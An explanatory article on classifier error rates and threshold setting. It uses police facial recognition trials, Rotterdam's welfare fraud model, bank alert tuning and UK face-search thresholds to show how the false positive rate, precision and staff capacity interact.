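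In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure of classifier performance?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) conceded that the AUC is legitimate if the decision about one case also depends on other cases, but thought the conditions it then assumes seldom arise in practice. Top-k selection makes each decision depend on the other cases, so their exception covers a common kind of rule. But a benefits office that can investigate only 170 of its 1,000 claims is not equally likely to flag 1% of them or 99%. On either side's account, the AUC averages over situations that the office will never face. An office that knows roughly where its threshold will be learns more by comparing sensitivity and wrong flags near that threshold.

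### Errors per face and errors per alert

Published error rates often don't show what share of a classifier's flags are wrong. In live facial recognition, police cameras scan passers-by and software scores how closely each face resembles the photographs on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. A score at or above the threshold triggers an alert, which officers check before deciding whether to approach the person. Almost no one who walks past is on the list, so dividing false alerts by faces scanned gives almost exactly the false positive rate. The share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision, is the number of false alerts divided by the number of all alerts.

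Police in Western Australia began a trial of live facial recognition in June 2026. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites the force's interim figures of more than 905,000 faces scanned, 209 alerts and eight incorrect alerts. The force divided the incorrect alerts by the number of faces and reported an error rate of 0.0009%. As a share of alerts, the errors come to 3.8%, more than 4,000 times as high. For the whole trial, Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives nine incorrect alerts out of 292 and an error rate of 0.00065%, again as a share of faces.

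London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) also divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, based on ten people wrongly flagged among more than three million faces in a year. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the number of alerts at 2,077, so about 0.5% of them were false. The deployments listed in the Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) for January to the end of August add up to almost the same two rates.

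A trial at London railway stations shows how much the share of faces wrongly flagged can differ from the share of alerts that are false. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
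|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Met, January to August 2026 | about 4 million | about 2,370 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

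Of the three forces, British Transport Police had the lowest rate of false alerts per face scanned but the highest possible rate per alert, because its only alert was false. A single alert is too few to support any general conclusion about the system.

A shopper who isn't on the list needs the rate per face, which is her chance of a false alert when she walks past the van, while an officer who receives an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that it is wrong. The term "false alert rate" sounds like the rate per alert but usually means the rate per face. At Cricklewood in August 2026, one of the Met's six alerts (17%) was false, but the force's table shows a false alert rate of 0.028%. The local news site South East Londoner reports that the Met's rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Those figures must be shares of alerts, since no plausible rate per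 face would be near 87.5%.

The formula also helps explain why the share of alerts that were wrong in 2024–25 was about six times as high in Western Australia as at the Met. Western Australia had only about twice as many false alerts per face scanned, but the Met had more than three times as many correct ones, which accounts for more of the gap. If a force uses the same system in places with fewer wanted people, its precision will fall even if the software works as before.

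All of these false positive rates are far below the limit suggested in official guidance. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, suggests that a rate of around one in 1,000 is acceptable, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At that rate, Western Australia would have had about 1,380 false alerts alongside its 283 correct ones, so 83% of its alerts would have been wrong even though it met the guideline.

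### What counts as a wrong alert?

The numerator can be disputed too. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, who rejects dividing the errors by the number of faces scanned. He says the true error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. His objection to the denominator is reasonable, but his alternative doesn't measure how well the software recognises people on the list, which is its task. Someone it recognises correctly may still be acquitted. The police say none of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested, so his figure would also leave them out.

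He is right, however, that an alert can be correct without leading to anything the public would consider a success. Only 42% of the alerts in Western Australia led to an arrest. Many of the others concerned registered sex offenders, whom officers identified and spoke to.

Some alerts are never confirmed as true or false. The Met's 2026 table counts these separately, and up to the end of August it lists nearly 40 alerts as true but unconfirmed, about three times the number of confirmed false alerts. If all of these were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.5% to about 2%. That is still low, but the increase would be larger than the published error rate.

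### Message scanning

On a much larger scale, online platforms scan messages and uploads for images of child sexual abuse. American companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, which forwards reports to police abroad. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 of these reports in 2024. It found nothing criminal under German law in 99,375 of them, or 48%.

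The 48% figure describes what German police have to sort through, and how many people's private material reached them without evidence of a crime. It doesn't mean that the scanning software was wrong 48% of the time, because some reports come from users, and some images are illegal in the United States but not in Germany. Many reports also start with software that looks for copies of known images, which works differently from a classifier that judges new ones.

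The German count gives the number of reports but not the number of messages scanned, which is the opposite gap to the one in the police figures on faces. Nobody can work out a false positive rate from it. The rate could be tiny, because platforms that scanned ten billion messages with a false positive rate of 0.001% would still wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

### The figures a deployer must publish

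To let outsiders compute the volume of errors, a deployer has to publish four counts for the same period and the same threshold:

- the cases it scored
- the cases it flagged
- the flags that turned out to be wrong, with a definition of "wrong" and the number that nobody checked
- the cases with the condition that it failed to flag, or an estimate of them

The first three counts give precision and, when the condition is rare, a good approximation of the false positive rate. Adding the fourth gives the base rate and sensitivity. A deployer that prefers to publish rates can give the base rate, sensitivity, false positive rate and total number of cases, and anyone can calculate the counts from those. Neither accuracy nor the AUC can replace any of these figures.

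Some police forces already publish the first three. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the watchlist size, faces seen, alerts, and confirmed and unconfirmed errors for each deployment. On 12 December 2025, the force's cameras in central Manchester detected 40,766 faces and produced 15 alerts, of which 13 were confirmed as true and two were unconfirmed.

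Missed cases are harder to count, because nothing happens when the software misses someone. The bank could investigate a random sample of the customers it didn't flag, but only about one in 1,950 of them is a launderer, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. It would do better to sample more heavily just below the threshold and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. Police can put volunteers on a test watchlist and count how many the cameras recognise.

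Such tests can disagree widely. After Essex Police resumed facial recognition deployments in April 2026, its supplier, Corsight AI, reported 173 alerts and no false matches among 353,000 faces. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had found that the software recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist, but in a Cambridge University evaluation it recognised just over half. If all 173 alerts were correct, the cameras would have missed about 20 listed people at the laboratory's recognition rate and as many as 170 at Cambridge's. The laboratory's false positive rate of 0.017% would have produced about 60 false alerts, but the company reported none. The force may have used a different threshold or a shorter watchlist, or some errors may have gone unnoticed among the 30 alerts that led to no intervention.

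## What happens when staff numbers set the cut-off?

Police officers beside a camera van can check every alert because there are so few. A benefits office or a bank usually has more suspicious cases than its investigators can check. With top-k selection, staff work down a list ranked by score until they run out of time, and the last score they reach becomes the threshold.

When staff numbers set the cut-off, each person's treatment depends on everyone else's scores. For example, a claimant might score 0.27 at an office that can investigate 170 claims a week. The office holds her payment if the 170th-highest score that week is 0.2, but pays her the same day in a busier week when it is 0.3.

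### The shadow price of an investigation

A limit on staff time adds one term to the cost model. Each investigation now uses up a place that another claim could have had, so the office should hold a payment only if doing so is worth the lost place. If λ is the value of that place, the office should hold the payment when *p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP + λ, and the threshold becomes

*t* = (C_FP + λ) / (C_FP + C_FN)

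Economists call λ the shadow price of the limit, meaning the amount by which the total expected cost would fall if the office could investigate one more claim. If the office can investigate every claim worth investigating, λ is zero and the formula is unchanged. Otherwise, λ raises the threshold just enough that the office can investigate every flagged claim.

If a wrong flag costs €100 and a missed claim costs €400, the best threshold without a limit on investigations is 0.2, and the office investigates 170 claims. The table shows what happens if the office has capacity for a different number of investigations and uses all of it.

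| Places per week | Cut-off | Misstated claims missed | Cost ratio the cut-off seems to imply | Value of one more place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.5 | 55 | 1 | €150 |
| 170 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | €0 |
| 254 | 0.1 | 8 | 9 | −€50 |

A finance director who cuts the team from 170 places to 63 also raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. Each week, the office will miss 35 more misstated claims and wrongly flag 72 fewer correct ones. It still thinks a missed claim is four times as bad as a wrong flag, and the €150 shadow price accounts for the higher threshold. Anyone who tried to infer the office's view of the two errors from the threshold alone would wrongly conclude that it now considers a missed claim no worse than a wrong flag.

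A manager can also use the shadow price to decide when hiring is worthwhile. At 63 places, one more investigation would save €150, so the office should add it if doing so costs less than €150 beyond the costs already counted. The saving shrinks with each added place and reaches zero at 170. Beyond that, extra investigations cost more than they save. An office with 254 places would be €2,400 a week worse off if it filled them all than if it stopped at 170.

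### Rotterdam's ranked list

Rotterdam used top-k selection to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The city had about 33,000 recipients, too many to interview regularly, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy review by the municipality. Each year, the city agreed with its council on a number of re-examinations rather than a cut-off score, so elected politicians had a say in how many people would be investigated.

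Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* gives the fullest account of Rotterdam's model. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model, its source code and, through the city's mistake, its training data. Rotterdam built the model with help from the consultancy Accenture. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' opinions of the person, some of which were about physical appearance. It was trained on past investigations labelled as fraud or no fraud, although the fraud label also covered unintentional breaches of the rules. The version used in 2020 and 2021 combined 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, to give every recipient a score between 0 and 1.

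Lighthouse Reports gives two figures that seem to conflict for how many people the city selected. It reports an average of about 1,000 a year out of some 30,000, or roughly 3%, but also writes that the city referred the top 10%, which would be 3,000. An appendix largely explains the difference. The city had no fixed threshold and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. It might skip someone it had investigated the year before, so the selection could reach further down the list, and anyone in the top 10% was likely to be investigated. The city's own code for checking bias also defined "high risk" as the top 10%. The 10% figure is best understood as a definition used in testing and a rough limit on how far down the list investigators might go. The score of the last person they reached is unknown.

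An employee then examined each case without knowing how the city had selected the person. The model never decided whether someone was entitled to benefits. Some of the people selected only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, thousands of people have been investigated because of high scores since 2018, and hundreds have lost their benefits.

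Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. When the city chose people at random, it found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. If the 50% improvement applies to that figure, about 315 of every 1,000 people investigated because of the model would have had an irregularity, and the other 685 would have done nothing wrong. Random selection would have found about 210 people with irregularities. The model's ROC curve ran only slightly above the diagonal that represents chance, and the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed it for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but a better ranking should find far more irregularities among the people at the very top of the list.

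The municipality took a more favourable view, stating that from 2018 to 2021, investigations based on the model led to terminated benefits and repayment demands more often than random or themed investigations did. This is consistent with a modest improvement. However, *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

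Staff numbers limited the results more than the model did. If 21% of 30,000 recipients had an irregularity, there were about 6,300 cases to find. With 1,000 investigations, even a perfect model could have found only 1,000 of them, a sensitivity of 16%. Rotterdam's model would have found about 5% of the cases. Better scores could not have brought the city close to the sensitivity that a hospital or a bank would expect.

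The journalists also tested who got high scores. Age mattered most, and younger people scored higher. When they changed only the language variables, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to be in the high-risk group. When they changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in that group. These tests used the top 10% of the training data, not the city's selections. They can't show whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the investigation outcomes.

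Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and went back to selecting people at random. It planned a successor that had to be at least 1% more effective than random selection, a low bar for such an intrusive procedure. The city gave up on the successor because it couldn't rule out the use of information related to nationality or origin, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The entry also says that the old algorithm did not process age, but the model file that the journalists examined contradicts this.

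### Alert tuning in banks

Banks that monitor payments for money laundering are similarly short of staff, but regulators give them less freedom to set the threshold to suit. A monitoring system raises an alert when, for example, a customer's cash deposits in a week exceed a set amount. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group that was arguing the rules were too burdensome, surveyed 19 banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports, about one for every 25 alerts. A report records only a suspicion, so the share of alerts that involved real crime could be lower still.

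Banks tune these thresholds by testing above and below them. In above-the-line testing, analysts look at alerts just above the current threshold. If almost none of them led to a report, the bank has grounds for raising the threshold. In below-the-line testing, the bank temporarily lowers the threshold and has analysts review a sample of the extra alerts. If many of them deserve a report, the original threshold is too high. Together, the tests estimate how much the bank would gain or lose by moving the threshold slightly, which is the estimate needed for the cost formula.

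The manual for American bank examiners warns banks not to tailor the volume of alerts solely to existing staff levels. In 2018 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network fined U.S. Bank $185 million, partly because it had capped the number of alerts based on how many staff it had. The bank's own below-the-line tests had shown that the caps were causing it to miss suspicious transactions, but it stopped the tests and kept the caps.

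Rotterdam decided how many people to investigate and let that number determine the cut-off. The American regulators want banks to choose a defensible threshold and then hire enough people to deal with the alerts. They think a bank facing a high shadow price should hire more analysts rather than raise its threshold. This makes sense where the law requires a bank to report what it finds suspicious. But it does little to limit the number of alerts, because a bank is more likely to be fined for missing a launderer than for troubling an honest customer.

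### When matching capacity works

Matching the threshold to capacity can also be the best policy. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* works out when this is true by modelling services that people can request without being flagged, such as cancer screening or student advice. In the model, a flag makes someone more likely to request the service, and the service allocates its places at random if there are too many requests.

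The paper's example has 100 people, whose chances of needing the service are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an algorithm that ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for the service unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. The table compares capacity matching with a fixed, prediction-based rule that always flags the top 40%. Its figures are the expected numbers of people served who need the service, calculated from these assumptions.

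| Places | Fixed rule (top 40%) | Capacity matching | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21.0 | 26.0 (flags top 60%) | 26.0 (flags top 60%) |
| 20 | 14.0 | 14.0 (flags top 20%) | 14.2 (flags top 30%) |
| 10 | 7.0 | 5.0 (flags nobody) | 7.1 (flags top 30%) |

With 40 places, the fixed rule leaves ten of them empty, so capacity matching does better. With ten places, unprompted requests alone fill the service, so capacity matching flags no one, and the places go to people no more likely than average to need them. The fixed rule then does better because it brings in more people who need a place, even though many of them won't get one.

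In general, an organisation should flag at least enough people to fill its places, and sometimes more. Capacity matching, which means flagging just enough people to fill the places, is best when places are plentiful or when nobody gets the service without a flag. A fixed threshold is best only if it happens to be set at the right level, and it stops being best when staffing changes.

The paper also simulated an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 hospital stays in New York. A physician assistant covered 200 patients per shift and could check only some of them. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% and top 40% of patients led to up to 40% fewer timely treatments than the best threshold. With 10 to 30 checks per shift, a model with an AUC of 0.806 found up to 22.8% more sepsis cases than one with an AUC of 0.826, because it performed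 better at the thresholds in use. The size of these gains is uncertain because a clinician estimated how likely the assistant was to check a patient with or without an alert.

Welfare investigations resemble the paper's case in which nobody gets the service without a flag, since hardly anyone asks to be investigated. The paper's result for that case is only weak support for Rotterdam's method of ranking everyone and filling the places, because it counts only how many people in need get served and treats a wrong flag as harmless beyond using up a place. If there are enough places for everyone, it recommends flagging everyone, which may be sensible for screening reminders but would be a terrible way to run fraud investigations.

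### Does ranking spare people?

The usual defence of top-k selection is that scarce attention should go to the riskiest cases. The municipality argued that a re-examination has a considerable impact on people, and that the model helped to limit re-examinations mostly to people whom there was good reason to examine. Dutch case law gives this some support. The country's highest social security court has accepted that municipalities may, for reasons of efficiency and cost, focus on groups where a check is more likely to be useful, as long as the selection doesn't discriminate. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government added that targeted checks avoid asking a large group of citizens for more information.

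The number of people spared by targeting depends on what the organisation holds fixed. Rotterdam fixed the number of investigations, so a better ranking changed who was investigated but not how many. On the figures above, about 685 of every 1,000 people investigated would have had no irregularities, compared with 790 under random selection. That is a worthwhile but modest reduction of 105. If the city had instead fixed the number of irregularities it wanted to find, it could have found 315 with 1,000 investigations rather than the 1,500 needed under random selection, so 500 fewer people would have been investigated.

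The main objection is the burden on the other 685. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out advice on the Rotterdam case from a committee convened by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. A re-examination is not formally a fraud investigation, but the committee noted that recipients can find the invitation stressful and feel accused by it. The committee would allow more profiling if the city used re-examinations to help people correct mistakes. This fits the cost model, because a friendlier procedure makes a wrong flag less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold.

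A second objection is that a team with spare capacity will investigate weaker cases. A team with a quota of 1,000 investigations will do 1,000 even in a year when only 600 people have scores that justify one. Pressure for results can have the same effect, as when British police abandoned a stricter face-match threshold that produced fewer investigative leads. The benefits office can protect claimants by adding a minimum score, so that it investigates only claims that are in the top *k* and score at least 0.2. Some investigators would then have nothing to do in a quiet week, which managers tend to dislike.

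Ranking by risk can also direct attention to the wrong cases. Studies of how to spend a limited budget generally conclude that an organisation should rank cases by how much good acting on each would do. Rotterdam's model predicted whether there was any irregularity, so a trivial error and a large overpayment could count the same. Someone very likely to have made a small mistake would rank above someone somewhat less likely to be claiming thousands of euros too much.

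### What random checks can find

An office that investigates only the top of its list misses any type of fraud that gets low scores. That type then never appears in the data used to train the next model, and the office may take its absence as evidence that the ranking works.

Rotterdam's training data shows how this can distort a model. About half of the people in it had an irregularity, compared with 21% in the random sample, because many had been selected through tips or themed investigations of particular groups. People under 27 made up nearly 7% of welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880 of them. Rotterdam's had 52, and the model gave young people high scores based on those few examples.

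Below-the-line testing only partly solves the problem, because it covers just the cases slightly under the threshold. A random sample of all unflagged cases can also reveal fraud among people with very low scores. Suppose the benefits office sets aside 20 of its 170 places each week for unflagged claims chosen at random. After 50 weeks it would have checked 1,000 of these claims and found about 24 misstated ones. It could then estimate that it misses between 12 and 28 misstated claims a week, when the true figure is about 20. The office would find roughly four fewer misstated claims each week, because the claims that would otherwise have filled those places score around 0.2.

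The random sample also puts more people with correct claims through an investigation, and the office can't tell them that anything about their claim looked suspicious. El Aazani and colleagues still recommend combining profiling with random samples, to avoid tunnel vision and feedback loops. Rotterdam investigated some people at random while the model was in use. Without those cases, the city would have had only the 50% irregularity rate in its training data, and could have believed that irregularities were more than twice as common as they were.

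## Who chooses the match score in police face searches?

Police face searches use both a ranked list and a cut-off. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and software runs a one-to-many search, comparing the picture with every photograph in a database. British police call this retrospective facial recognition because it happens after the event. They run most of these searches on the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* reports more than 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the picture by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

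The search has two settings. The candidate list length is the largest number of faces the software may return, and the match threshold is the lowest score at which it returns a face. With a list length of 20 and no threshold, the operator always gets 20 faces, even if the suspect isn't in the database. With a threshold, the list can be shorter or empty. The list length mainly limits the operator's work, while the threshold determines how often someone unconnected with the crime appears in the results.

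The match score is the software's measure of how similar two photographs are. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that they show the same person, because that chance also depends on whether the suspect is in the database and how many other people are. Each supplier has its own scale. British forces use thresholds of 0.64 on one product and 55 on another, and nobody can tell from those numbers which is stricter.

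A bigger database produces more false matches, because each photograph is another chance of finding a lookalike. If two pictures of different people have a probability *q* of scoring above the threshold, a search of *N* photographs for someone who isn't among them returns at least one wrong face with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. When *q* is one in ten million, that happens in about 1% of searches with 100,000 photographs, almost 10% with a million and 86% with 20 million. A threshold that suits a live camera with a few thousand people on its watchlist may be much too low for a national database.

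### What the laboratory measured

The best public evidence on the national database is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the database's Cognitec software for the Home Office. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had another photograph among about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people who did not. With no threshold, the right person was the top match in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A supplier could truthfully advertise that as 99.9% accuracy, but without a threshold every search for someone outside the database returns a stranger.

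The laboratory therefore measured two rates at each threshold. The true identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false identification rate is the share of searches for people outside it that return anyone. These correspond to sensitivity and the false positive rate, but count searches rather than people. The last two columns show what would happen in 1,000 searches if half were for people in the database.

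| Threshold | True identification rate | False identification rate | Right person returned | Only strangers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 459.5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 487 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 495 | 13.5 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 497.5 | 65.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 499 | 163 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about 36 more of the right people and adds about 14 false results, which many police officers would think worthwhile. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only four more and adds about 150 false results, or roughly 37 for each extra person found. Most of the benefit comes from the first step, from 0.90 to 0.85, which finds about 28 more people and adds one false result.

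These counts understate the number of strangers involved, because the false identification rate leaves out lookalikes returned alongside the right person. At a threshold of 0.70, perhaps a third of the successful searches would also list someone else. The balance between correct and false results also depends heavily on the assumption that half of the suspects are in the database. If only one in ten were, the same threshold would return the right person in about 100 searches and only strangers in 293.

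The laboratory's test conditions were easier than those in police work. Its 401 volunteers came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, and their photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Police pictures are often worse. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays a Guardian report, mentions blurred photographs and frames with several faces. A poor picture can lower the right person's score, so a threshold of 0.90 would probably miss more than 8% of suspects in practice. The laboratory notes that forces may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

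The other large difference is the size of the database. According to POST, the national database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, about 90 times as many as the test used. If every comparison carried the same risk of a false match, the test's false identification rate of 2.7% would rise to about 92% at that size. The true figure is probably much lower, because the false matches in the test clustered on certain faces and many people had none, but the 2.7% still can't be taken as the rate for real searches. At a threshold of 0.90, the test found no errors in 3,914 searches, which is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,300.

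### One threshold, unequal errors

The overall rates average over large differences between groups. The next table shows the false identification rate at a threshold of 0.80 and the true identification rate at 0.90, by the ethnicity and sex of the person in the searched picture.

| Person in the searched picture | False identification rate at 0.80 | True identification rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
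| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black female | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black male | 0.4% | 83.0% |

On the reported figures, the false identification rate for Black people is more than 130 times the rate for White people. It is well established that there is a gap, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of the White figure is as large as the figure itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches. The Black female figure comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

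At a threshold of 0.90 the false matches disappeared for everybody in the test, but the software then recognised Asian people more often than White people, and White people more often than Black people. Raising the threshold replaced unequal false matches with unequal missed matches, which do a different kind of harm. A false match can bring the police to an innocent person's door, while a missed match leaves a crime unsolved, which harms the victim but not the person the software failed to recognise.

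A false match puts people in the database at risk, not the suspect. They usually belong to the same demographic group as the suspect, so a search for a Black woman tends to wrongly return another Black woman whom the police once photographed. The laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, the share of searches that wrongly return someone would fall from about a third to 13% if the searched pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. This is because most people arrested are White men, for whom false matches are rare. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate but would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong faces. Asian men account for 7% of the arrests but would make up 27% of those faces.

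Removing the threshold would make those shares more equal, but every search for someone outside the database would then return a stranger. The laboratory points out that a threshold increases the relative imbalance between groups while reducing false matches for all of them. A force that looked only at each group's share of the wrong faces could therefore prefer the setting that wrongly lists the most people.

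### The 2024 reversal

Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK police forces. Home Office tests in 2022 found more false matches for women than for men. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council then ordered a higher threshold.

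According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. After forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that a once effective tactic now produced "results of limited benefit", the council lowered the threshold again.

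Wilding and Boffey place the reversal in the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises a November 2026 report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. According to that summary, the council told chief constables about the changes in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month. The accounts agree if the council ordered the increase in October. Either way, the higher threshold probably lasted only a few weeks.

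Nobody has published how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true identifications. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the results that disappeared in 2024 were strangers, and most of the leads that forces complained about losing were false. But pictures in real searches are worse and get lower scores, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. A force could check by running a sample of old searches at both thresholds and counting how many of the extra results from the lower threshold investigators had confirmed. Banks run similar tests above and below their alert thresholds.

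The police in effect made the choice internally. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office published the laboratory's results that December. Neither it nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the database was using, so outsiders don't know which row of the laboratory's table is closest to current practice.

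Weak evidence suggests that the setting is now fairly loose. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, attributes to the inspectorate a count of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is even higher than the 56% from before the increase. But the two figures may not cover the same databases, since some forces also search local ones, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

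### Is a wrong face on a list harmless?

The police have a stronger case for a low threshold than the word "biased" suggests. A flag in a face search only puts a picture on a screen, and an operator may need a few seconds to reject it. A false positive then does very little harm compared with failing to identify a rapist. A chief constable who thinks missing a suspect is 40 times as bad as looking needlessly at a stranger's photograph could defend even a threshold of 0.70, at least using the laboratory's figures and assuming that half of the suspects are in the database.

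The Home Office makes a version of this argument. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* describes the police as confident that training and established practice protect the public from the bias. According to the council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database as of November 2025. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, from the inspectorate HMICFRS, credits the technology with quickly identifying suspects and missing or dead people, and with reducing the need to circulate their pictures in the media.

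All of this depends on people catching the software's mistakes, which the inspectors found they don't do reliably. Experienced investigators generally understood that a match is a lead to check. Some less experienced ones did not, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Biometric Update also reports that roughly a third of officers either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification or were unsure.

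Few forces were well placed to notice errors. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. According to council figures cited by LBC, only two forces audited the required share and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

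Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology only becomes useful if its users accept racial and gender bias. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time, which should matter to forces even if they set aside the harm to the people wrongly listed. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says innocent people have already been arrested, and cites a man held for nine hours and a roofer taken to court. Such cases are hard to trace to a threshold unless the force recorded the search and the score.

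The group also criticises officers for treating a match as evidence "rather than a probability score". The criticism of how officers use the results is fair, but it repeats the common mistake of calling the score a probability. An officer who reads 0.85 as an 85% chance of guilt may be more dangerous than one who ignores the score.

The police argument is sound if the checks work, but the inspectors' findings are a good reason to doubt that they always do. The inspectorate also found that forces generally couldn't show that retrospective searches had improved their performance, and often lacked the information to judge. When forces objected to the higher threshold, they could say how many leads they had lost, but apparently not how many crimes they would have solved with them.

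### Thresholds for live cameras

Police are much more open about the thresholds they use with live cameras. The Metropolitan Police, which uses software from the Japanese company NEC, raised its minimum match score from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64 and the Home Office has adopted it. An official log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists the same threshold for the Welsh port of Holyhead. Over three days that month, a camera there compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 people and produced no alerts.

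Lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.58 could introduce a racial bias that the laboratory did not find at the higher setting. Computer Weekly quotes the laboratory's earlier test of the NEC software, which found that false positives increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and began to affect significantly more Black people than Asian or White people. The MP Dawn Butler noted in 2024 that police can lower a threshold without oversight from a judge.

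South Wales Police, which lost a court case over its live cameras in 2020, has a stricter internal rule. It also uses 0.64, but an officer who wants to set a lower threshold must give "a full rationale" in the application to deploy the cameras. Officers can still lower the threshold, but a named person's reasons are kept on file. The council could have asked for something similar when forces demanded a lower threshold for the national database, along with figures on how many of the missing leads were useful.

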